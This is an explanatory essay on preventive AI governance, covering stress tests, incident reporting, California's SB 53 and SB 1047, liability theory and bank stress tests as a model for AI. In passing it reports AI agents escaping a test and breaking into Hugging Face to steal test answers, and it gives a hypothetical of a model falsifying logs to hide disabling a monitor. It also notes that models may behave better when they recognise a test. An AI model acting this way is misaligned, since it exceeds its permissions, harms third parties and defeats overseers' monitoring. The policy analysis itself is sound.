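# Reviewing AI before harm occurs: stress tests, incident reporting and legal pressure on companies

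## What are stress tests and incident reports, and when do they apply?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules were introduced or first enforced after someone got hurt, when a victim sued, a regulator investigated or a legislature responded with a new law. Two mechanisms from older industries act earlier. A stress test puts a system under deliberately adverse conditions and compares the result with a standard set beforehand. Banks, for example, are tested against a hypothetical recession. An incident report is a company's notice to an authority about a failure of its system. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed them for decades.

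Stress tests and incident reports are both new in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveyed the field as of July 2025 and found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) only in China and the European Union. California passed a reporting law two months later, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

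Before-the-fact rules impose duties before harm occurs, such as a duty to test a chatbot before selling it. After-the-fact rules impose consequences once harm has occurred, such as a duty to compensate a user the chatbot has injured.

### One chatbot, from training to the courtroom

Suppose a company builds a chatbot called Wren. (Wren and its mishaps below are imaginary.) To train it, the company's computers process a vast amount of text and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Under California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or has begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. If Wren needs 3 × 10^26 operations, its maker is a frontier developer from the start of the training run, while a start-up that uses a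 hundredth as many is not. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties.

The company then evaluates what Wren can do and how it behaves, and the stress test is part of this stage. The company might first write down that a single failure will delay the release, then have testers simulate a thousand users who spend hours trying to coax a poison recipe out of Wren. A test without that pressure would show only how Wren treats polite people. If the company hadn't set the standard beforehand, it could look at the result and decide that whatever happened was tolerable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, includes a version of this prior standard. Companies that sign it define risk tiers in a written framework, which they settle at least two weeks before the model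 goes on the market, and add a safety margin for what their assessments may have missed.

A pre-deployment review is any check that someone must finish before a system goes into use, and a stress test before release is one kind. If outside chemists must read Wren's safety documents before launch, that is also a pre-deployment review, even though nobody has stress-tested Wren.

Engineers at the company that built Wren may rely on it to write code long before the public sees it. This is internal use, which means use of a model inside the company that built it, before or after public release. Outsiders cannot see this stage, and some legal duties don't cover it. SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so Wren's maker can give it to every employee without triggering the duties that come with deployment. But the law also requires large frontier developers to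 send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer has to act on stress-test results only if a rule or a promise requires it. Signatories of the EU code promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable under their own criteria. Otherwise they must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. California requires less at this stage. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, and a large one must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but neither has to wait for approval.

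Wide use exposes an AI model to situations that no tester thought of. Suppose that, forty messages into a conversation, Wren tells a man's daughter the wrong dose of his medication, and he ends up in hospital. If the law makes the event reportable, the company must file an incident report within days of learning about it. A court ruling would come much later, because the family first has to find a lawyer, file a claim and prove that Wren's answer caused the injury. By then, the company may have retired the model.

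### What counts as an incident

Writers on AI use the word "incident" in two ways. Wei and Heim include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, and so does the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, count only harm that has happened. Under this narrower definition, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as Wren's wrong dose. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the same wrong dose when a pharmacist catches it in time. The narrower definition is more convenient because having a separate name for near misses makes it easy to ask whether a given law covers them.

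Each law then picks out the class of event that a company must report. In the EU AI Act, whose definitions the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
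- serious harm to property or the environment

The man in hospital is a plain example.

California requires reports of critical safety incidents, and he falls outside that category. SB 53 defines four kinds. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or a model's escape from control. The third is loss of control that kills or injures even one person. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind is reportable even when nobody gets hurt. For example, if Wren falsified its activity logs during internal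 use to hide that it had switched off a monitor, California would probably treat that as a critical safety incident. The EU definition probably would not cover it, because that definition requires harm. SB 53 would not require a report if Wren did the same thing in a test meant to provoke deception. New York has adopted California's definition.

The reporting threshold is the severity at which a company must report an event to an authority. For example, a rule might require companies to report injuries that need hospital treatment, but not milder ones. The referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which a company passes a user's conversations to the police. A company that does this only when a user names both a victim and a date has a high referral threshold.

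Most near misses in AI fall below the reporting threshold, which is unusual compared with other industries. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting such data in AI.

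People report their own mistakes more readily when the report cannot be used against them. A safe harbour is a promise that authorities will not use information reported in good faith to punish the reporter, as when an aviation regulator waives a fine for a pilot who reports an error. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing reporting duties with safe harbours or other incentives, since compliance has been low even under some mandatory schemes, such as the one for vaccine reactions. (It also uses the term in a different sense, for the legal protection of outside researchers who probe a company's models.) The EU code offers weaker protection. Its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop an authority from acting on the facts in it.

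### Red teaming, audits and licences

People often use "stress test" loosely for three other things. The first is red teaming, in which people try to break a system. Red teaming can supply the adverse conditions for a stress test, and the EU code lists it among many evaluation methods, including benchmarks and simulations. But a red team can work without a standard set in advance. It produces a list of ways to make Wren misbehave, and someone else has to decide whether the list is short enough.

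An audit checks whether a company follows its own rules. Wren's maker could pass one with a dangerous model by following lax rules, or fail one over unsigned forms even if the model is harmless. California's legislators removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, from SB 53 along with other requirements to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

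A licence is an authority's permission to release a system, and releasing it without one would be unlawful. An authority could make a licence conditional on a stress test, but the test alone gives nobody outside the company the power to block the release.

### How a report on past harm can prevent more

An incident report comes too late to help the man in hospital, but it can help prevent the next harm, which may be larger. Everyone who talks to Wren talks to a copy of the same model, so the fault that produced one wrong dose can produce thousands until someone corrects it. Other companies' models may share the fault. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick for getting past one language model's safeguards often works on others. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, made a similar case for the AI Incident Database, arguing that companies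 kept making the same mistakes because they had no shared record of failures.

How well incident reporting works in AI is still mostly inferred from other industries. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence from those industries that reporting systems can prevent costly accidents and recalls. Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the event. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

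Reports also prevent harm by improving the tests. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in real use. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes one reason: a system can look safe when testers judge it one exchange at a time and still fail over a long conversation. Wren's error came at the fortieth message, so its evaluators would have missed it if they had asked only single questions about doses. Once the company has traced the cause, it can write a test with long conversations in which the dose changes halfway through, and require the next version of Wren to pass.

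Under the EU code, signatories take serious incidents and near misses into account when they list a model's risks. They then write scenarios for each risk and use information such as past incident data to design their evaluations. A serious incident report must eventually include a root-cause analysis, which gives test designers details they need, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard that failed.

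Harm can now also occur during testing, before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, has published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour in one of the institute's own cyber evaluations.

### Who tests, who receives reports and who enforces

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the models, run tests on them and decide when to release them.
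- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its current name is in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it echoes an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence", whose effects Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, followed inside NASA.
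- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading systems before and after release, and has no regulation to enforce.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026.
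- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of US states. California's can pursue civil penalties under SB 53, and New York's will enforce parts of that state's RAISE Act, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.
- Courts decide lawsuits over harm, and they decide whether a regulator's order stands when a company challenges it.

Public authorities can also use legal pressure, which is the use or threat of orders, investigations, lawsuits or new laws to make a company change its practice. This can work without winning a case or passing a law. For example, a minister might tell Wren's maker to lower its referral threshold or face a bill that would require it to. If the company rewrites its policy within the week, the pressure has worked without the bill being passed.

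## Why has AI governance mostly acted after harm?

AI governance has tended to come late for four reasons. Courts usually need an injury before they can act. A new technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. The companies that build AI models hold most of the evidence about them. And companies and politicians have resisted rules that would have applied sooner. None of these explains the delay on its own, and some of the delay can reasonably be defended.

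### Lawsuits start with an injury

Anyone hurt by a product can sue its maker, even if no legislature has passed a law about that kind of product. Liability is therefore the default way to govern a new technology, but people usually can't sue until somebody is hurt. The family in the Wren example has no claim until the wrong dose puts the father in hospital.

Some legal powers are exceptions because they can be used before harm occurs. A court can issue an injunction, an order to stop a dangerous activity, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against business practices that are likely to cause substantial injury. But somebody still has to show that the injury is likely, which is hard when the only people who have seen the model's dangerous behavior work for the company that built it.

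Liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when that reason is strong enough. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risks of their own activities better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves decisions about precautions to them.
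- **Ability to pay.** A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may never sue if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people.
- **Administrative cost.** A regulator has to check companies whether or not they hurt anyone. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, later pointed out that courts examine a company's conduct only after harm, which is cheaper and lets them look more closely.

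A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the middle two conditions into a formula. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue, y is the value of the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the company spends too little on care.

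Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $10 million to $1 million, so the precaution saves $9 million, well above its price. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that victims sue, and the company could pay only $50 million before going bankrupt. If the harm occurs, the company expects to pay 0.8 × $50 million, or $40 million, which is 40% of the damage. Reducing the chance of harm by 9 percentage points therefore saves the company only $3.6 million, so it skips the $5 million precaution. It would have to expect to pay about 56% of the damage for the precaution to be worth buying.

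A rule requiring the precaution would fix this, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to the average. If a second company could cause only $20 million of harm, the rule would force it to spend $5 million on a precaution that would save just $1.8 million. A company far more dangerous than average would do only what the standard required, although it should do more. Shavell's usual answer is to set a minimum standard, lower than it would be under regulation alone, and use liability to push the more dangerous companies beyond it. Liability adds nothing once lawsuits are very unlikely or companies could pay for only a small part of the harm.

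How well liability works for AI depends largely on the size of the harm. It might work reasonably well when a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose, because there is a known victim, a chat log and a defendant that can afford to pay. It looks much weaker against a catastrophe. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for requiring official approval of frontier models, says that people understand these models too poorly to prove negligence and that the damages could bankrupt the company responsible. It adds that courts are unlikely to penalise a firm for following standard industry practice, so liability gives firms little reason to invent better safeguards. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reviews another argument for regulating in advance, which is that AI harms may stay latent for a long time, as harms to privacy and public health often do.

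Courts act late because lawsuits require an injury, but that doesn't explain why legislatures left so much to the courts. Governments imposed safety rules on airlines and drug makers even though people could sue them. Shavell thought societies had been broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. By that standard, the most capable AI models look like candidates for regulation, so something else must have held regulation back.

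### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described one obstacle to acting earlier. Early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

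*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why governance tends to come after harm. A technology's effects become visible only after people have deployed it widely and adjusted their lives to it, and by then companies and users have an interest in keeping it as it is. The benefits also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and diffuse.

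The same article compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and concludes that its starkest versions are too pessimistic. Governments made manufacturers clean up their cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the roads, but they did catch up, partly because scientists already understood air pollution when the engines were new. Nuclear power and civil aviation became safe through competent operators and several layers of protection, so that one failure seldom led to disaster. Control has been hardest where the cause of a risk is new, where the risk depends on how people react, or where a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. That last description fits general-purpose AI well. A system that writes code, answers medical questions and drafts emails can cause harm in many different ways, so a regulator cannot prevent it by blocking just one.

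Still, ignorance only partly explains why AI governance has mostly acted after harm. In 2024, the California bill SB 1047 named cyberattacks among the harms it was meant to prevent, two years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Legislators had identified the right kind of danger but lacked proof that it was close. Collingridge's warning about lost control fits AI better. In September 2026 the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the genie was out of the bottle, because anyone can already download and alter countless open-source models.

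### The companies hold the evidence

Developers run the tests, keep the logs and see how people misuse their models, so they know things that legislators don't. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise and argues that government bodies should be able to verify what the companies tell them.

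Other industries have abused this position. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the suppression of independent tobacco research undermined state efforts to protect consumers, and how oil companies misrepresented critical data while the energy industry's internal documents recorded climate risks. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks.

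The imbalance matters even if nobody hides anything, because the public learns of a danger when a company decides to publish. Bommasani and colleagues drew heavily on companies' own documents to show how the evidence of danger had grown by June 2025. OpenAI had rated its risk levels "medium" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomy. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A company can also judge a warning sign by its own standard and tell nobody. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, OpenAI did this with the future shooter's account.

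Companies' keeping evidence private makes the other obstacles worse. Victims struggle to prove negligence without the company's records, and legislators who wait to act until they know more depend partly on companies for that information.

### California's SB 1047

California nearly adopted an early rule when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and used 10^26 operations in training (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). It targeted "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

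Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes a clause requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. Developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, so the state would not always have had to wait for an injury. Outside auditors would have examined each company's safety practices every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen development. The bill was close to Shavell's combination of a minimum standard and liability.

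OpenAI fought the bill, and some technology executives called its premise science fiction. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict rules to even the most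 basic functions of a large system. He wanted any framework to rest on evidence about where AI was heading, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

The objection to a size threshold had some merit. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom had requested that September, found in 2025 that developers needed less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. Yet in 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 differs mainly in its obligations, as it relies on disclosure and incident reports and has no shutdown requirement or mandatory audits. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had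 weakened the bill. This suggests that the obligations a law would impose mattered more than how it selected companies.

The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That September, Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved SB 1047's critics wrong. He believed the bill would have covered the incident, which state officials said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, also called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

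Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated as threats changed. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who had signed the letter opposing SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level. Most of the other signatories declined to comment or did not respond. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had once opposed. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

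The break-in vindicates Wiener on one point, because it showed that AI agents can carry out a real attack that nobody asked for. It was wrong to dismiss that as "science fiction". But the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is far less serious than mass death, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have spotted the weakness in time. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI made a more modest claim that is easier to accept, that California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to guard against loss of control. The incidents that companies disclosed that summer also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, not from the small specialised developers that worried Newsom.

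Resistance delayed and weakened California's rules, but not without a governor who had other objections. It was strongest while the harm was still hypothetical. OpenAI changed its position and Newsom issued his order after the break-in.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules have better arguments than "science fiction". A legislature that acts early may measure the wrong thing, as California may have done with computing power, and statutes are slow to amend. Compliance can also burden small firms more. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, but 20% if it earns $5 million. SB 1047 mostly avoided this problem by covering only very expensive models, but that limit exposed it to Newsom's charge of false assurance. It is hard to write a rule that avoids both objections, because exempting small companies leaves their models unchecked.

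In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) studied the EU AI Act while it was still being negotiated and found its obligations on data quality and human oversight problematic. They proposed making liability the key mechanism instead, with responsibility divided carefully between AI developers and deployers.

Waiting has also worked before, as it did with car pollution. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible. Many AI harms would meet that condition. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its maker can correct it and users can claim their money back. However, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, or undo a pandemic that a model helped someone start. Even small, reversible harms add up when one fault, like Wren's, reaches every user.

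Policymakers can have evidence to act on before such harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm, and they also count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence. The nuclear example makes AI forecasting look a little more reliable than it is, because physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion, while nobody has an equally good theory of how a model might escape control. The same report records that in 2025 some experts thought societal-scale harm from AI could be months away, and others thought it was decades away.

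Policy researchers call this problem the evidence dilemma. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, says that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if AI capabilities advance suddenly. By November 2026 the evidence had grown. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that formerly hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns", and they cite models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They still think the dilemma is real, because AI changes so quickly that a premature rule could entrench an ineffective policy.

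Their solution is to start with rules that produce evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information about risks, which government bodies can check and legislators can use to write better laws. Some of the report's writers also worked on the 2025 California report that proposed this approach, so they are partly assessing their own idea. Collingridge similarly wanted societies to keep their options open and prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, so that they could change course once they knew more.

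A disclosure rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for more knowledge. If companies hold the evidence, the rule will reveal more than waiting for them to release what they choose. Disclosure helps much less with sudden, irreversible harm, because the first convincing evidence might be the harm itself. The argument for a binding standard in advance is much stronger for that kind of risk, even though legislators will probably get some details wrong.

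### Where the rules came first

Some AI governance is preventive. The EU AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, which is why Kretschmer and colleagues called it a radical departure from conventional technology policy. American states have also acted in advance on some matters. By mid-2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, Utah required chatbots in a variety of uses to disclose that they are artificial, and Colorado had enacted a duty of care for developers and deployers of AI systems. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks whether or not anything has gone wrong.

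Scholars, by contrast, may have focused more on preventing harm than on responding to it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that prevention has dominated the debate on responsible AI, while researchers have paid comparatively little attention to who should compensate victims and how.

"Reactive" more fairly describes enforcement and American policy on the most capable models. Even Europe wrote its rules long before it could enforce them. Negotiators were in the final stage of talks on the AI Act in 2023, but the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

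## What made bank stress tests work, and does the model carry over to AI?

A binding standard set in advance is only useful if somebody can check whether a company meets it. Bank regulators have run such checks since 2009 with stress tests, which let them make a bank fix a weakness before a recession. The method carries over to AI only in part. Testers can already write harsh scenarios for an AI model, but they have no equivalent of a bank's capital and no reliable way to estimate the amount of harm from a test result.

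### A bank stress test, step by step

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can lose more money and still repay everyone it owes. Regulators compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. For example, a business loan might count in full and a US government bond not at all.

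Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $90 billion of capital, which is 9%. The law professor Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes the usual steps of a test, which for this bank might go as follows:

1. **Scenario.** The regulator describes a deep recession in which unemployment jumps and the prices of houses and shares collapse.
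2. **Data.** The bank gives the regulator details of its loans, investments and income.
3. **Loss model.** The regulator's model estimates how many borrowers would default and how much the investments would lose. After counting the bank's income, it puts the cost at $50 billion.
4. **Pass mark.** The bank has $40 billion left, or 4% of its risk-weighted assets (assuming that these stay the same). The minimum is 4.5%, or $45 billion.
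5. **Consequence.** The bank must raise $5 billion. Usually it does this by paying its shareholders less and keeping the money.

If a bank has capital C and risk-weighted assets A and must keep a capital ratio of at least m, a loss of L leaves it short by mA − (C − L). Here the shortfall is 45 − (90 − 50) = 5.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now adds the fall in the bank's ratio, here 5 percentage points, to the 4.5% minimum. The bank must therefore hold 9.5%, or $95 billion, in normal times, so it is again $5 billion short. (The real rule includes a few other terms.) Until it closes the gap, it faces limits on what it can pay out.

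The result is very sensitive to the loss model. If the estimated loss had been $45 billion instead of $50 billion, the bank would have just passed and owed nothing.

### Why investors believed the 2009 results

In early 2009, investors could not tell which American banks were sound. The usual capital ratios had given little warning of the crisis, so investors could learn little from a regulator's assurance that a bank met them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators responded by testing the 19 largest bank holding companies. In May, the Fed published its estimate that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession got worse. It found that 10 of them were short of capital, by $74.6 billion in total, and named each bank and its shortfall. By November, nine of the 10 had covered their shortfalls, and the Treasury put more public money into the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

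Publishing results like these is dangerous because if a regulator announces that a bank is weak, lenders and depositors may rush to take their money out and cause the failure the regulator feared. Judge argues that regulators could take this risk because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Regulators hesitate to run a public test that might turn up bad news if they have no money to contain the damage. This funding meant they could make the test severe and publish whatever they found.

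The timing helped too, because the economy was already in trouble. Regulators could base the scenario on hardships banks were facing, which made it hard to dismiss as far-fetched. They also published estimates for each type of loan and explained their methods, so outsiders could compare the results with what they already knew.

Judge credits the tests with giving people credible information about the banks and helping the recovery. The information and the rescue money arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to separate their effects on the recovery. But her main point still holds, because regulators could run an honest test only with rescue money available.

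### What went wrong later

Regulators kept the tests after the crisis, but the special conditions of 2009 did not last. One problem since then has been predictable scenarios. The Fed's standard scenario is a severe recession in which interest rates fall, as they usually do in recessions. It used that scenario again in 2023, while central banks were raising rates quickly to fight inflation. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed that March after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The Fed had not yet started testing the bank, but a scenario with falling rates probably would not have revealed the weakness anyway.

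Banks can also change their holdings to suit the test. Suppose the regulator's model assumes that office loans would lose 10% of their value and warehouse loans 5%, when the two are equally risky. The bank in the example could swap $100 billion of office loans for warehouse loans, which would cut its estimated loss by $5 billion and let it pass without becoming any safer.

This is the main argument against showing banks the model, but the Fed has been moving towards showing them more. A 2025 proposal would require it to publish its model documentation and scenarios every year and to invite public comment on material changes to the models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal* (2026), the American Bankers Association and five other groups welcomed the plan that February but asked for public comment on every change to the models.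 They also opposed moving the start date of the test's projections from 31 December to 30 September, which they thought would make the results more volatile.

The banks' complaint is reasonable, because a 10% error in the loss model would cost the example bank $5 billion, and it can't contest an error it can't see. But a bank that can find the errors can also exploit the ones that favour it. Using several scenarios and changing them from year to year would help, because a swap that helps the bank in one recession may hurt it in another. AI testers face the same choice about what to disclose. If they publish their test questions, developers can train models on them, and if they keep the questions secret, a developer has no good way to challenge a mistaken grade.

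### What an AI version would need

The table compares the parts of a bank stress test with their closest equivalents in AI. The last row covers the rescue fund, which made it possible to publish the 2009 results, although the fund was not part of the calculation.

| Part of the test | Banks | Closest thing in AI | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Owners' money that absorbs losses | Safeguards, such as filters and monitoring | Only loosely, with no common unit |
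| Scenario | A severe recession | Simulated attacks, misuse and long conversations | Yes |
| Loss model | Estimates losses from records of past defaults | A way to estimate real harm from test failures | No |
| Pass mark | A legal minimum, such as 4.5% | Risk limits in a developer's own framework | Yes, but each company sets its own |
| Remedy | Raise a stated amount of capital | Delay, restrict or retrain the model, or add safeguards | Yes, but the test doesn't show how much is enough |
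| Rescue fund | $700 billion of public money in 2009 | A fallback for people who depend on a failing model | No |

Scenarios are the easiest part of a bank stress test to copy. The thousand simulated users who try to coax a poison recipe out of Wren, the imaginary chatbot, are already a scenario. But a single recession scenario tests most of a bank's business at once, while a general-purpose model needs separate scenarios for medical advice, hacking, fraud and everything else people use it for. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Unlike a portfolio of mortgages, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

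Capital requirements are much harder to carry over to AI. They work for banks because a dollar of capital can absorb a dollar of loss from any source, so the regulator doesn't have to predict which loans will go bad. AI safeguards are specific to particular harms. A filter that blocks poison recipes does nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's network, so a regulator can't add up Wren's safeguards into one figure like a capital ratio. A developer could hold money or insurance against accidents, which would improve its incentives in Shavell's model of liability, where companies discount any harm larger than their assets. But that money would compensate victims after the harm, whereas a bank's capital prevents harm by keeping the bank open, so its depositors lose nothing.

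AI testers also have no loss model. Suppose Wren gives a usable recipe to 2 of the 1,000 simulated users. To estimate how many people that would kill, the testers would have to know how many real users would ask, how many of those would act on the answer and how many could have found the recipe elsewhere. Banks can answer the equivalent questions from decades of records on which borrowers stopped paying, but nobody has similar records for AI.

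Incident reports could help testers begin to estimate how many injuries a given failure rate causes. For example, developers could report every known case in which a chatbot gave a dangerous dose, along with the number of medical conversations it had. This would work best for frequent, fairly small harms. It would do little for catastrophes, because testers would have enough records only after several had happened. For those, they would have to rely on simulations and expert judgement, and their estimates would be far less certain than a bank regulator's.

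Without a loss model, the pass mark is also harder to justify. An authority could decide that no more than one attempt in 10,000 may succeed, but it would struggle to explain why the limit should be one and not ten. Signatories of the EU code set their own risk tiers, whereas banks can't choose their own 4.5% minimum capital ratio. A common limit for AI would be somewhat arbitrary and lack the justification of a capital ratio, but it would still be useful because it would stop each developer from picking a standard that its model happens to meet.

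Remedies are less of a problem. The bank in the example learns that it needs exactly $5 billion, whereas a developer whose model fails learns only that something is wrong. The developer can still add a safeguard and retest until the model passes. But it may fix only the failures the testers happened to find, much like a bank that swaps its office loans for warehouse loans.

The rescue fund is relevant to AI even though models don't suffer bank runs, because an authority might be just as reluctant to publish bad news about a model as about a bank. If thousands of hospitals depended on Wren and a test found that it makes serious errors under pressure, announcing this could cause chaos in the hospitals, and describing the weakness in detail could show attackers how to exploit it. The authority would find it much easier to be candid if the hospitals had already practised switching to another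 system. Judge's account of 2009 suggests arranging that fallback before the test, since a tester with no way to contain the consequences has a motive to go easy on the model.

### AI in Britain's financial stress tests

British financial regulators have come closest to running bank-style stress tests for AI. Most of their plans would still test banks, using scenarios that involve AI. This avoids much of the difficulty above, because regulators testing a bank against an AI-driven market crash still have capital to measure, data to use and a pass mark to apply.

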